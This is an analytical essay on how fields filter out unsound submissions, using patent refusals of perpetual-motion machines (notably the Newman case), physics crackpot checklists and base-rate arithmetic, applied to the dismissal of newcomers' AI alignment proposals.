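# Crank filters, "don't roll your own crypto" and the dismissal of AI alignment proposals

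## What a filter decides and how to count its errors

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. The literature contains many definitions of "alignment", not all of them compatible, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists. A common definition covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists still largely don't know what goals, if any, today's systems have, so much current work aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

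*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that researchers often differ over what they are trying to align. Someone who pictures a tool for carrying out tasks will call it aligned when it carries them out reliably. A method that achieves this may be no use to someone who is worried about a far more capable system with plans of its own. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a method "works" even if they agree on the facts.

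An alignment proposal is a suggested way to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Newcomers' proposals tend to resemble one another. The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) guessed in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning begin with some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI". The same ideas keep coming back, so the field has built up standard objections, which are reasons to think that a whole class of proposals fails. One standard objection to training an AI helper is that the helper may be misaligned too.

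An exchange under *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows what a dismissal can look like. The proposal required an AI to work out how a more powerful agent would think. The critic asked why this might be hard to implement and how it might go wrong even if it worked as specified, questions that would fit any proposal. The critic added that people with alignment proposals should spend at least five minutes thinking about why they might not work. The proposer named a serious flaw (anyone who knows what a smarter mind would think is already that smart), but found the remark about five minutes rude. The critic said no insult was meant.

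Some alignment researchers defend this brusqueness by pointing to older fields. Patent offices refuse perpetual-motion machines, physicists and mathematicians pass around checklists of crackpot signs, and cryptographers tell beginners not to roll their own crypto. Each of these is a filter, a rule for rejecting submissions without fully examining them. Do these examples justify alignment researchers in doing the same?

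These filters are supposed to catch cranks, people who persist with a claim that specialists have shown to be wrong. The word describes a pattern of behaviour, so being an outsider or being wrong once doesn't make someone a crank. The proposer on LessWrong found a flaw in the idea and said so, which is the opposite of how a crank behaves.

### Three decisions

"Dismissing" a proposal can mean declining to read it, to endorse it (by publishing it, funding it or granting it a patent), or to rely on it (by running a real system whose safety depends on the proposal being right).

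The older filters serve different decisions. A physicist with a full inbox uses a crackpot checklist to decide what to read. A patent examiner already has the application in hand and must decide whether to endorse it. Cryptographers use their maxim to warn people against relying on a cipher to protect real secrets when nobody else has tried to break it.

A good record at one of these decisions is poor evidence about the others, because each is justified under different conditions. Declining to read a proposal is reasonable if surface signs go together with unsound work and if missing a good proposal does little harm or someone else will read it. Refusing on principle to endorse it requires more, namely knowledge firm enough to say in advance that it can't work. Declining to rely on it requires much less. A careful engineer can refuse to use a cipher she thinks is probably fine, because nobody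 has yet shown it to be safe and she has an alternative, even if that is only to wait.

Cryptography is an awkward precedent for leaving proposals unread. People come to trust a cipher when others study it and fail to break it, which requires reading it.

These decisions can also have different answers within alignment. Conjecture's *Productive mistakes not perfect answers* says flatly that all current proposals fail, and that none of the approaches under discussion looks good enough on its own. It still calls for more work on them, because they yield tools and ideas for attacking the problem. That position firmly rejects relying on the proposals but supports reading them and probably funding them. Conversely, a stock reply suggested in *LW team is adjusting moderation policy* tells newcomers to read the existing discussion until they are sure they aren't repeating "the same arguments as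 the last dozen new users". This may be a sensible way to ration attention, but it doesn't show that the next newcomer is wrong.

### The arithmetic of a filter

A filter makes a wrong rejection when it turns away a sound submission, and a wrong acceptance when it lets an unsound one through. How much each error matters depends heavily on the base rate, the share of submissions that are sound.

Write p for the base rate, s for the share of sound submissions that the filter passes, and f for the share of unsound ones that it passes. Of everything received, a fraction ps is sound and gets through, and a fraction (1 − p)f is unsound and gets through. The sound share among the submissions that pass is therefore

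ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, the economist Johan Fourie (2026) builds a model of journal screening that depends on the same quantities.

Suppose 1,000 alignment proposals arrive and 5 are sound, so p is 0.005. Suppose also that the filter passes 60% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones.

| Invented example | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
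| Sound | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Unsound | about 50 | about 945 | 995 |
| All | about 53 | about 947 | 1,000 |

The filter raises the share of sound proposals from 0.5% to about 5.7% and cuts the number to read from 1,000 to 53. It also rejects two of the five sound proposals, or 40%. About 94% of the proposals that pass are still unsound, so passing is only a reason to read a proposal. Rejection is weak evidence too. A rejected proposal has about a 0.2% chance of being sound, compared with 0.5% before filtering, so the low base rate accounts for nearly all the doubt about it. And when a journal rejects a paper only because no referee had time for it, as Fourie notes, the rejection is no evidence against the paper.

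A filter's power is the ratio of s to f, which is 12 in the example. When the ratio is 1, the filter discards work without improving the quality of what remains. This can happen even with signs that look respectable. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) simulated a rule that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has adopted to limit submissions from authors who have never published at a major venue. In their model, the blocked papers were about as good as the admitted ones. Authors who had entered in the latest cycle made up about 29% of the pool but led 76% of the blocked papers, although the model gave them the same spread of ability as everyone else. Past acceptance was a weak sign of quality because it had itself depended on noisy reviews.

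Nobody seems to have measured p, s or f for alignment proposals. The nearest figure is in *Raemon's Shortform*, where Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, described about 30 new users to process each morning and thought that the team rejected more than three-quarters of them for posting text written by AI. But that is a rejection rate for all topics, based on how people produced the text, and estimating a base rate requires somebody to judge the content. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax (2025) argues that the base rate is very low, because many more people have fooled themselves with a chatbot's help than have made a real discovery. The post lists telltale signs, such as a fondness for the words "recursive" and "quantum", but eggsyntax says that an idea's validity depends on its content, however its author came by it.

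The base rate also depends on what "sound" means. If a sound proposal must solve alignment, then in the Conjecture researcher's view the field had not yet received one. The base rate is higher if contributing a useful tool or idea is enough, and a filter that accepts only complete solutions then wrongly rejects many more proposals than its users suppose.

Wrong rejections are hard to count because the evidence is in rejected submissions that nobody reads. LessWrong has tried to fix this by publishing its rejections. Ruby, a moderator, expected in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023) that some people would look through them and point out mistakes. Some rejections in LessWrong's *Moderation Log* have been labeled "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags", which lets moderators give an honest reason to stop reading without claiming that the post is false. One rejected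 comment offered the materials of a course on AI safety and alignment that its writer had taught at Princeton. The log gave no reason for the rejection, which looks wrong, though the comment may have been in the wrong place.

Publishing the rejected proposals helps less than one might hope. In the invented example, two of the 947 rejected proposals are sound. An auditor who read 100 of them at random and judged each one correctly would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the filter had rejected no sound proposals.

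### When reading everything is better

The formula leaves out what reading costs and what a sound proposal is worth. Let c be the cost of one full reading and V the value of finding one sound proposal, in the same units, and assume for now that a full reading always gives the right answer. Someone who reads everything, instead of only what the filter passes, gains the sound proposals that the filter would have lost. Per submission received, this gain is p(1 − s)V. The extra reading costs (1 − q)c, where q = ps + (1 − p)f is the share that the filter passes. Reading everything is better when

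p(1 − s)V > (1 − q)c

In the example, finding two more sound proposals takes 947 more readings, so reading everything is better if a sound proposal is worth more than about 474 readings. Arbuzov and colleagues use a working figure of two hours for a proper review. At that rate the threshold is about 950 hours, or roughly half of one researcher's working year. Anyone who thinks alignment is an important unsolved problem would surely consider a sound contribution to it worth that much time.

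Scott Alexander's *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019) defends the same conclusion with a thought experiment about a box that prints scientific hypotheses. Half are false, and the other half are true and as important as relativity. Alexander thinks the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and still pretty good if only one hypothesis in a thousand were true, because people could test them. A commenter who had once argued the same way replied that communities also need to vet ideas, since they make progress by treating some conclusions as established and building on them.

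A box of cancer drugs is valuable because a trial can separate the good ones from the bad. Reading is a much worse test. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. These results measure disagreement and can't show which committee was right, but the committees can't both have been reliable.

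Suppose, generously, that a full reading catches every sound proposal and approves only 1% of the unsound ones. Someone who reads all 1,000 proposals approves 5 sound ones and about 10 unsound ones. Someone who reads only the 53 that passed the filter approves 3 sound ones and, on average, half an unsound one, provided that the reader and the filter don't tend to make the same mistakes. The approved list is about one-third sound in the first case and 86% sound in the second. The first list is better for choosing seminar topics, since it has all five sound proposals, but relying on it to keep a powerful system safe would be dangerous, because about two-thirds of its proposals are unsound.

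Expert time is also limited. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, and Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing them took about 184,000 expert hours, three-quarters of which went to papers that the conference rejected. Spending two hours on each of Raemon's 30 new users would take 60 hours every morning. Ruby concludes that the right standard depends on volume, and that with ten times as many newcomers the moderators might have to accept many more wrong rejections. The inequality above doesn't include the number of submissions, so volume alone can't change the answer. Volume matters for two reasons, both of which worry Ruby. Each further hour of an expert's time is harder to spare, which raises c, and a sudden crowd may be less well prepared than earlier newcomers, which lowers p.

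Repetition also affects how to count errors. johnswentworth complained that funders can't treat newcomers as independent bets when most of them are betting on the same idea. If hundreds of submissions are versions of one proposal, a careful reading of the best version covers most of what needs checking in the others, and a standard objection records that reading. This is the best argument for standard objections, but it requires that the new proposal really belongs to the old class and that the first verdict was correct. If the verdict was wrong, the field loses every version of the idea at once, and each new rejection makes the mistake look better supported. A commenter on johnswentworth's essay disputed such a verdict, denying that the ideas in question were bad and calling them entire research topics.

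Some filters fall between a glance and a full reading. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a funnel in which an automated check removes papers that aren't ready, other authors rank short summaries of the rest, and only the finalists get full reviews. It used a little over half of today's expert hours and accepted 95.5% of the papers that belonged in the top 3–10%, against 74% under the present system. The result depends on assumed error rates for the new kinds of judgment and on a conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions, a far higher base rate than 0.5%, which makes filtering easier.

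AI reviewers reduce the effort of a first look even further, but they make their own errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel checked complaints that leading AI systems had raised about clean copies of real papers. It judged 30% of the mathematical complaints false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the complaints about general issues. A filter that rejected papers because of those mathematical complaints would reject many sound papers.

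Authors can also use the same tools. In Fourie's model, when a journal screens by rules that a machine can apply, authors can run the machine first and fix whatever it would catch, without improving the paper's contribution. In the invented example, if such polish raised f from 5% to 20%, the sound share among the proposals that pass would fall from 5.7% to about 1.5%. Something similar may already be happening on LessWrong. Eight months after first describing the flood, Raemon reported that the machine-written submissions had become more sophisticated, with talk of months of experiments on the internals of language models, and that the moderators sometimes disagreed about whether a submission was legitimate.

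## Patent offices and perpetual motion

LessWrong's moderators often have to guess a post's quality from the way it looks. A patent examiner who receives an application for a perpetual-motion machine is in a much better position, because the examiner already knows from the laws of physics that it can't work. This is the strongest kind of filter, because the examiner can judge the claim itself, regardless of who the inventor is or how the application reads.

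### The two laws

Under the first law of thermodynamics, energy is conserved. A machine can change energy from one form to another, as a motor turns electricity into motion, but it can't create any. A machine that runs in a repeating cycle ends each cycle in the state where it started, so the energy stored inside it hasn't changed, and the energy it put out must equal the energy it took in. Some of that output is waste heat from friction and electrical resistance, so the useful output is smaller than the input. A machine can put out more energy than it takes in by running down a store, such as a wound spring, but only until the store is empty.

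A machine's efficiency is the ratio of its useful output to its input. If a machine had an efficiency η greater than 1, its owner could feed a fraction 1/η of the output back into the input and keep the rest. At an efficiency of 125%, four-fifths of the output would keep the machine running, and the other fifth could be drawn off indefinitely. This is why examiners treat any machine with more output than input as a perpetual-motion machine, even when its inventor rejects the name.

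The second law also rules out some machines that would conserve energy, such as a ship that drew heat from the sea and turned all of it into motion. No process can take heat from one source and convert it entirely into useful work, as Kramer (1988) puts the law in *In Re Newman*, a law-review note on the best-known American perpetual-motion case. Kramer adds that some motion can go on forever, such as the current in a superconductor, which breaks neither law because it does no useful work.

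These laws apply to every design. An examiner needs to know only what goes into the machine and what comes out, so a new arrangement of magnets makes no difference. The one gap is that an inventor can say the extra energy comes from a source nobody has noticed. Like a windmill, such a machine would not break the first law, so the examiner needs evidence as well as a law to judge whether the source exists.

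### The Academy's refusal of 1775

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining any machine announced as a perpetual motion. The same resolution covered solutions to three old problems in geometry: squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube.

The Academy gave its reasons in its *Histoire* for that year. It held that perpetual motion was absolutely impossible. Even without friction, a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause, so a finite force can't go on doing work forever. The Academy also thought that the search did harm, because it had ruined more than one family and used up the money and talent of mechanics who could have done useful work. From more than seventy years of reading proposed solutions to squaring the circle, it had concluded that the people who sent them understood neither the nature nor the difficulty of the problem.

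Only the argument about cause and effect shows that the next machine will fail. The argument from experience shows how often such machines have failed, and the argument about ruined families would be a reason to discourage inventors even if one of them might succeed.

The Academy was right about the machines, but it was more certain than its evidence justified. Physicists established the conservation of energy as a general law only in the mid-nineteenth century, after some of the first papers on it were rejected. In 1775 the Academy had good grounds for ruling out machines made of weights and wheels, but much weaker grounds for ruling out those that used heat or electricity. The Academy also left an inventor with a working machine no way to have it examined.

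### How an American examiner refuses a machine

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) can't decline to read an application. An examiner who rejects one has to explain the legal reason in writing.

Section 101 of the patent statute allows patents only for inventions that are "new and useful" (the utility requirement). Section 112 requires the application to describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it (enablement). A machine that doesn't do what its inventor claims fails both requirements, since nobody can teach others to use a machine that doesn't work.

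Examiners follow the USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2014), last revised in November 2024. Its chapter on utility, the *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement*, is surprisingly lenient. The examiner must begin by presuming that the inventor's statement about what the invention does is true. To reject it, the examiner has to show that a skilled person would more likely than not doubt the statement, giving reasons and, where possible, published evidence. The burden passes to the applicant only after the examiner has done this. The applicant can then change the claims, argue or send in evidence, and the examiner has to consider every substantive point in the reply.

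The manual does recognise inventions that are "wholly inoperative" or whose usefulness is "incredible", though an invention that works crudely or only in part still counts as useful. Its examples come from court cases and include a perpetual-motion machine, a "cold fusion" process, a way of changing the taste of food with a magnetic field and a method of controlling ageing. But the manual says such cases are rare, describes incredible utility as "a conclusion, not a starting point", and tells examiners not to turn the examples into an automatic rule.

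Examiners normally search earlier patents and publications to see whether an invention is new, but Kramer cites a 1903 decision, *Ex parte Payne*, that lets them reject a perpetual-motion machine as inoperative without this search. Under the current manual, examiners should cite the best earlier work readily available without applying it to the claims in detail, according to *How should examiners handle perpetual motion applications?*, a guide by the patent consultancy BlueIron. They must still read the application and answer the applicant.

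*35 USC 114* also lets the patent office's director require a model of an invention, and a regulation that BlueIron reproduces in *MPEP § 608.03* extends this to a working model for any purpose in the examination. The office rarely uses this power. According to the manual, as quoted by BlueIron, it doesn't ordinarily require a model to show that a device works, "with the exception of cases involving perpetual motion".

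British and European examiners reach the same result by a slightly different route, the requirement that an invention be capable of industrial application. Under both offices' guidance, a machine that works contrary to well-established physical laws fails this requirement. If an application claims only a particular construction, without saying that it is for perpetual motion, the European Patent Office's *Guidelines for Examination* tell the examiner to object instead that the application doesn't explain how to make the machine work. This closes a loophole that matters for the wrong acceptances discussed below.

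Kramer argues that patent offices should refuse patents on useless machines to prevent fraud, even though such patents stop nobody from doing anything useful. People take a patent as a sign that the government has checked the invention. In *Estep v. United States* (1955), a court dealt with a scheme to sell shares in a company that was supposedly about to market a motor that needed no fuel.

### Newman's energy machine

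Joseph Newman, an inventor from Lucedale, Mississippi, applied for a patent on August 18, 1980, and a year later titled his invention "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". In *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described it as looking much like an ordinary electric motor or generator with an extraordinarily long coil. Depending on the version, a magnet weighing 90 to 500 pounds rotated or moved back and forth in or beside a coil containing up to 9,200 pounds of copper wire. Batteries supplied the current, and a rotating switch attached to the magnet, called a commutator, repeatedly connected and disconnected them.

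Newman's theory was that matter consists of spinning particles of electromagnetic energy, which behave like gyroscopes. He said that his machine released some of this energy in accordance with Einstein's equation E = mc². A machine that really turned matter into energy wouldn't violate the first law of thermodynamics, because it wouldn't be creating energy from nothing. Nobody could have tested the claim by weighing the machine, because it would have to convert less than two millionths of a gram to produce 5 watts for a year.

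An examiner rejected Newman's patent application on August 24, 1981, and again on January 6, 1982, for failing to teach a skilled person how to make and use the invention. Newman appealed to the patent office's Board of Appeals, whose three members unanimously upheld the rejection that November. The Board accepted that a skilled worker could build the motor in Newman's drawings, but said that it could never run at more than 100% efficiency, because that would make it a perpetual-motion machine.

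The Board then said that when an invention contradicts known scientific principles, the examiner need only point this out. The applicant must then show either that the invention doesn't violate the principles or that the principles are wrong. Newman had appealed to Einstein to argue that his machine didn't violate them, but the Board found no evidence that he was converting any mass and no instructions that would let anyone else do it. Newman had also run a model of his machine during the hearing. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit noted in *Newman v. Quigg* (1989) that the Board's decision didn't refer to the demonstration.

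**A finding for Newman.** Newman sued in January 1983. The district court appointed a special master, an outside expert who examines evidence for a judge. It chose William Schuyler, a former head of the patent office. Newman's side had reports of tests at universities and elsewhere that seemed to show the machine producing more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. Kramer mentions a NASA physicist, Lawrence Wharton, who had volunteered to help the patent office and came to believe that the machine's efficiency was well above 100%. The patent office had an affidavit from an employee of the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the federal measurement laboratory, who called the result impossible.

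Schuyler was sceptical of Newman's theory and found nothing to support it. But he found "overwhelming" evidence that the prototype put out more energy than it took in, and no factual evidence to the contrary. He concluded that Newman should get his patent if he met the other requirements.

Schuyler was wrong about the machine because he treated the test reports as the evidence and the laws of thermodynamics only as a reason for scepticism. The laws summarise an enormous number of measurements, many of them better than Newman's, and the reports would have had to be more reliable than all of those measurements to outweigh them. The office had a sound argument that the machine couldn't work, but Schuyler had noticed a real weakness in its case, since it had never measured the machine.

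The district court rejected part of Schuyler's report and sent the application to a new examiner. In November 1984 the examiner provisionally rejected it and ordered Newman to submit working models to NBS for testing. Newman refused, arguing that he had already demonstrated one, and the office declared the application abandoned. The Federal Circuit held that the abandonment couldn't end his court case. In October 1985 the district court also ordered him to hand over a machine.

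That order allowed NBS to take the machine apart or destroy it. In 1986 the Federal Circuit let the test go ahead but ruled that nobody could dismantle the machine without Newman's consent. The patent office had said that NBS would dismantle it only after establishing that it worked, and the court reasoned that the only purpose of taking it apart then would be to find out why it worked. It held that the office "is not a guarantor of scientific theory". The court also criticised NBS employees for disparaging the machine before anyone there had tested it.

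This ruling helped inventors like Newman more than it may seem to. An inventor doesn't have to understand why an invention works. A machine that really put out more energy than it took in could have earned a patent even if everything Newman said about gyroscopic particles was nonsense, as long as his application taught others how to build it.

Newman's machine reached the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) for testing in January 1986. Newman came to set it up on February 10 with a pack of 116 nine-volt batteries. Robert Hebner, the physicist in charge, asked Newman where he wanted the output measured. Newman's lawyer advised him not to answer, and they left. NBS published its test plan in March, and Newman did not object.

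In *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986) measured the power drawn from the batteries with two different wattmeters. To measure the output, they connected resistors across the coil and used three techniques to find how much power the resistors turned into heat. Dividing output by input gave an efficiency between 27% and 77%. Two of the output techniques were known to read high, and after correction the best result was 67%. The machine's efficiency itself also varied, partly because sparks burned away the tape on the commutator, so the team kept replacing the tape to give the machine its best chance.

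Newman's side later complained that NBS had grounded the machine and filtered out sharp spikes of current. Newman's witness, the physicist Roger Hastings, said these spikes were the most important part of the output and might be recharging the batteries. The complaint is weak, because Newman had grounded the machine himself when he set it up, and the filter made the measured input slightly too low, which made the machine look more efficient than it was. Hebner and colleagues also checked the high frequencies separately and found less than 3% of the power there. The direction of the current showed that the batteries were supplying energy, not receiving it.

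NBS didn't test how long the batteries lasted, which was what had impressed Newman's witnesses. They had seen a conventional motor exhaust a set of batteries, which then ran a Newman motor for hours and afterwards ran the conventional motor again. Dry batteries recover somewhat when a heavy load is removed, which may explain part of this. But Newman's patent application claimed that his machine put out more energy than it took in, not that it made batteries last longer.

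At the trial in December 1986, Newman called Hastings and two engineers who had invested in the machine as witnesses. Newman didn't testify or attend. In February 1988 the district court ruled against him on both utility and enablement. It fully accepted the NBS results and inferred from Newman's lack of cooperation that he had known they would be bad. That inference seems to me the least secure part of the ruling, since a sincere believer might also distrust a government laboratory, but the measurements didn't depend on it.

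Newman appealed. He said that the court should have followed Schuyler's findings and that the test was unfair. The patent office also wanted the judgment set aside, arguing that Newman had abandoned his application. On July 5, 1989, almost nine years after Newman applied, the Federal Circuit rejected the office's argument and affirmed the ruling against him.

Newman could have won at almost any stage by producing a machine that passed. Kramer quotes the legal standard from an earlier case, which says the presumption against a perpetual-motion machine is so strong that "very clear evidence is required to overcome it". An inventor with a real source of free energy could meet this demanding standard with a resistor and a good wattmeter. Kramer ends by warning that science has been wrong before, which is a good reason to keep the test open to people like Newman, though not a reason for an examiner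 to expect the next machine to pass.

### Errors in both directions

The filter doesn't catch every perpetual-motion claim. In March 2002 the USPTO granted patent 6,362,718 to Thomas Bearden and four co-inventors for a "motionless electromagnetic generator", which consists of coils around a permanent magnet. According to the patent, an outside power source starts the device, and then part of the generator's output runs its control circuit. A permanent magnet isn't a fuel, so a device that kept running this way while powering anything else would be a perpetual-motion machine.

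The American rules help explain this kind of wrong acceptance. The examiner initially presumes that the inventor is right, and one credible use is enough even if the application makes other claims that aren't credible. An inventor who describes magnets and coils and says little about efficiency gives the examiner less to object to than Newman did with his title. The law of physics still rules out the machine, but someone has to notice that the application claims to break it.

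Most wrong rejections have been of inventions that broke no law of physics. The USPTO's guidelines acknowledge a number of cases before the 1980s in which the office thought it "incredible" that a treatment for cancer could work, and some of the decisions they cite are as late as 1990. In *In re Jolles* (1980), an inventor claimed compounds for treating leukaemia that closely resembled known cancer drugs. The office's board found the claim incredible despite supporting test results, and a court reversed the decision. According to the guidelines, courts have almost uniformly reversed such rejections when the applicant offered reasonable evidence that the treatment worked. The reversals show that the office was too quick to call the claims unbelievable, but not that the drugs cured anyone, because a patent requires much less evidence than approval to sell a medicine.

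Hair growth has a similar history. In *In re Ferens* (1969) a court upheld the refusal of a patent on a method of restoring hair, and older editions of the manual listed the case among their incredible inventions. Ten years later the office granted a patent on minoxidil as a treatment for baldness, and US regulators later approved the drug. The current list omits hair growth. Minoxidil shows that "nobody can regrow hair" was a poor reason for refusing a patent, though it doesn't show that Ferens's own method worked.

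Flying machines are a more complicated case. The office rejected the Wright brothers' 1903 application, partly because the examiner thought the machine wouldn't work. The application was also badly drafted, so prejudice against flight doesn't fully explain the rejection. The office granted them a patent in 1906, after a lawyer had rewritten the application. Success for one design is also no evidence that others work. In 1970, when jets were crossing the Atlantic every day, a court upheld the rejection of a flying machine that was supposed to work by flapping.

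A patent examiner can mistake a long record of failure for a law of nature. Centuries of hair tonics failed before minoxidil, but that showed only a low success rate among the things people had tried, not that an untried compound had to fail. Conservation of energy does rule out perpetual motion, even for an arrangement of magnets that nobody has tried.

Some rejections fall between these cases. *Patents on the Fringe*, by the law firm Sunstein, describes two applications from 2002 and 2003 for generating power by quickly heating a stream of gas to about 500°F, which was supposed to set off sustained nuclear reactions. Nuclear reactions do release energy, so the first law doesn't forbid this. The examiners rejected both applications as inoperative, which seems reasonable, since nuclear physics gives strong reasons to think that such temperatures are far too low. But that judgment requires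 knowing something about the proposed mechanism, which an examiner who relies on the first law can ignore.

### What makes the refusal defensible

Perpetual motion is an easy case because the physical law covers every design. In the earlier arithmetic, p is as close to zero as it ever gets, so even a harsh filter loses almost nothing. Specialists accepted the law almost unanimously long before Newman applied, and they still do. An alignment researcher who wants to refuse a whole class of proposals on this precedent would need a result of the same kind, not just a list of earlier failures.

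The other support is a test that can prove the examiner wrong. Everyone agreed that Newman's claim required power out to exceed power in, so it could be tested without settling the theory of gyroscopic particles. The measurement didn't have to be very precise either, because the corrected efficiency was at most 67%, far below 100%.

The test was easy only compared with the lawsuit around it, which lasted more than six years. NBS needed about three months and instruments that most research laboratories didn't have, and spikes in the current made accurate readings difficult. For much of the lawsuit, the patent office relied on the law alone, and it initially lost before a former head of its own agency. The measurements settled the dispute after an affidavit calling the machine impossible had failed to do so.

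## Crackpot checklists in physics and mathematics

A patent examiner can reject a perpetual-motion machine because it breaks a law of nature, but few of the theories that strangers send to physicists do so as plainly. Finding the mistake in one can take days, and more keep arriving. So physicists and mathematicians look for features that tend to accompany unsound work and that a reader can spot in a few minutes. Some have published checklists of these features, usually as jokes with a serious point.

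### Baez's crackpot index

John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, wrote the best-known checklist, *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*. According to a biographical note on a reprint, he learned the signs of a crackpot by moderating sci.physics.research, an online discussion group.

Surf Wiki's *Crackpot index* says that Baez proposed the index "semi-seriously" in 1992 and revised it in 1998. By August 1993, NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* had printed an early version, attributing it to Baez only tentatively. Wikipedia's *Crackpot index* lists a 1962 forerunner, Fred Gruenberger's "A Measure for Crackpots", which the RAND Corporation published.

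The revised version of Baez's *The Crackpot Index* gives every theory a starting credit of −5 points. Its 36 other items add between 1 and 50 points each, and many count every time they occur. A statement that nearly everyone agrees is false adds 1 point. Each mention of "Einstien", "Hawkins" or "Feynmann" adds 5, and offering prize money to anyone who finds a flaw adds 10. Using the phrase "hidebound reactionary" adds 20 points, as does emailing Baez to complain about the index, and comparing oneself to Galileo adds 40. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving any concrete testable predictions.

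To see how the scoring works, suppose an engineer called Marlow mails a physicist a paper on "Marlow's Law of Gravity". He begins by saying that he has worked on the law alone for nineteen years. He writes that gravity is the pressure of "etherium", an undefined substance that fills all of space but leaves the space between the planets empty. He admits that general relativity predicts the planets' orbits correctly but complains that it doesn't explain why masses attract. He also says that the Moon doesn't rotate and that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, both of which are false. He calls his law a PROVEN FACT but makes no measurable predictions.

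| What Marlow did | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting credit | −5 | −5 |
| Made two statements that are widely agreed to be false | 2 × 1 | −3 |
| Made one logically inconsistent statement | 3 | 0 |
| Wrote two words in capitals | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| Began with how long he had worked on the theory | 10 | 20 |
| Stressed that he worked on his own | 10 | 30 |
| Used a new term without defining it | 10 | 40 |
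| Complained that an accepted theory doesn't explain "why" | 10 | 50 |
| Named the law after himself | 20 | 70 |
| Gave no testable predictions | 50 | 120 |

The contradiction about etherium is enough to refute the theory, but it adds only 3 points to Marlow's score, while naming the law after himself adds 20. The index is better at measuring how much an author behaves like a crank than how likely the theory is to be wrong. Sticking to a mistaken statement after careful correction is close to the definition of a crank, but it adds only 5 points.

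Adding up points isn't a silly method in itself. For each sign, let r be the share of sound papers that show it divided by the share of unsound papers that show it. If the signs turn up independently of one another among sound papers, and also among unsound ones, then

odds that a paper is sound = odds before looking × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

with one factor for each sign the paper shows. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so an index could be accurate if somebody measured r for every sign and set the points to match. Nobody seems to have done this for Baez's index, or to have tried it on a set of papers whose errors are known. The signs probably aren't independent either. An author who claims to be Galileo is more likely than most to see a conspiracy as well, so adding 40 points for each counts much of the same evidence twice. And for a contradiction at the heart of an argument,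 r is zero, which no finite number of points can represent.

### Carroll's checklist and Aaronson's ten signs

The physicist Sean Carroll wrote *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist* (2007) as heavily sarcastic advice to outsiders who want scientists to take them seriously. Carroll explains that a scientist who paid equal attention to every claimed breakthrough would have no time for anything else, so scientists pay less attention to claims that conflict with what they already have good reason to believe. At first, an outsider who has made a real discovery looks like the many who only think they have.

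Carroll asks three things of such a person. The first is basic competence in the field, because someone who hasn't mastered what physicists already know is unlikely to see beyond it. The second is an honest attempt to answer the main objections. The third is a complete, transparent and unambiguous presentation, so that other people can work out the theory's predictions or repeat the experiment. Carroll had wasted time on people who asked him for an experimental result so that they could explain it with their theory, but a theory doesn't predict anything if its inventor has to supply the answers.

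Carroll illustrates the second requirement with a paper that claims to do without dark matter but conflicts with standard perturbation theory, the mathematics cosmologists use to work out how small irregularities in the early universe grew. A cosmologist would look in the introduction for a paragraph that admits the conflict and explains why the standard result doesn't apply, and would throw the paper away if there wasn't one. This takes about a minute and is a much better test than looking for capital letters, because someone who had really found a way around a well-known result would almost certainly know about the result and want to explain how they got around it.

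Commenters on Carroll's post pointed out that meeting all three requirements might not be enough. One said that scientists would probably ignore even a clear and competent outsider, because they don't have time to read all the good work by their favourite colleagues. Another satirically added further requirements, beginning with a PhD from a prestigious American university. Both comments are about who gets read, and neither gives a reason to think Carroll's requirements pick out the wrong papers.

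The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a mathematical counterpart in January 2008, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. People had been asking him about a new paper on graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same pattern of connections. Its author claimed a method that was always fast, meaning that its running time grew no faster than a fixed power of the networks' size. Aaronson hadn't read the paper and wanted to know how to decide in ten minutes whether such a paper was worth reading. Three commenters had told him it looked good. The author, whom Aaronson calls a serious mathematician, then retracted it because of an error.

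Aaronson admits that he pays more attention to a famous name, but he left names off his list because of the danger of elitism, so all ten signs are in the paper's text. Some are easy to check, such as whether the paper uses TeX, the free typesetting system nearly all mathematicians use. Others require a specialist. The last sign, which Aaronson calls the slipperiest but often the decisive one, is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He compares this to a friend in Boston who blindfolds you, drives you around for twenty minutes and then says you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs, but you are probably in Chinatown, because you never crossed an ocean.

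### Form and content

The signs on all three lists concern either form (the author's writing, credentials and behavior) or content (the claim and the argument for it).

| | Signs of form | Signs of content |
|---|---|---|
| Baez | Capitals, misspelled names, years of lonely work, mention of one's schooling, prize money, laws named after their author, comparisons to Galileo, talk of conspiracy | False, empty or contradictory statements, undefined terms, conflict with real experiments, no testable predictions |
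| Carroll | None | No command of the field, no answer to the main objections, a theory or experiment that nobody else can use or repeat |
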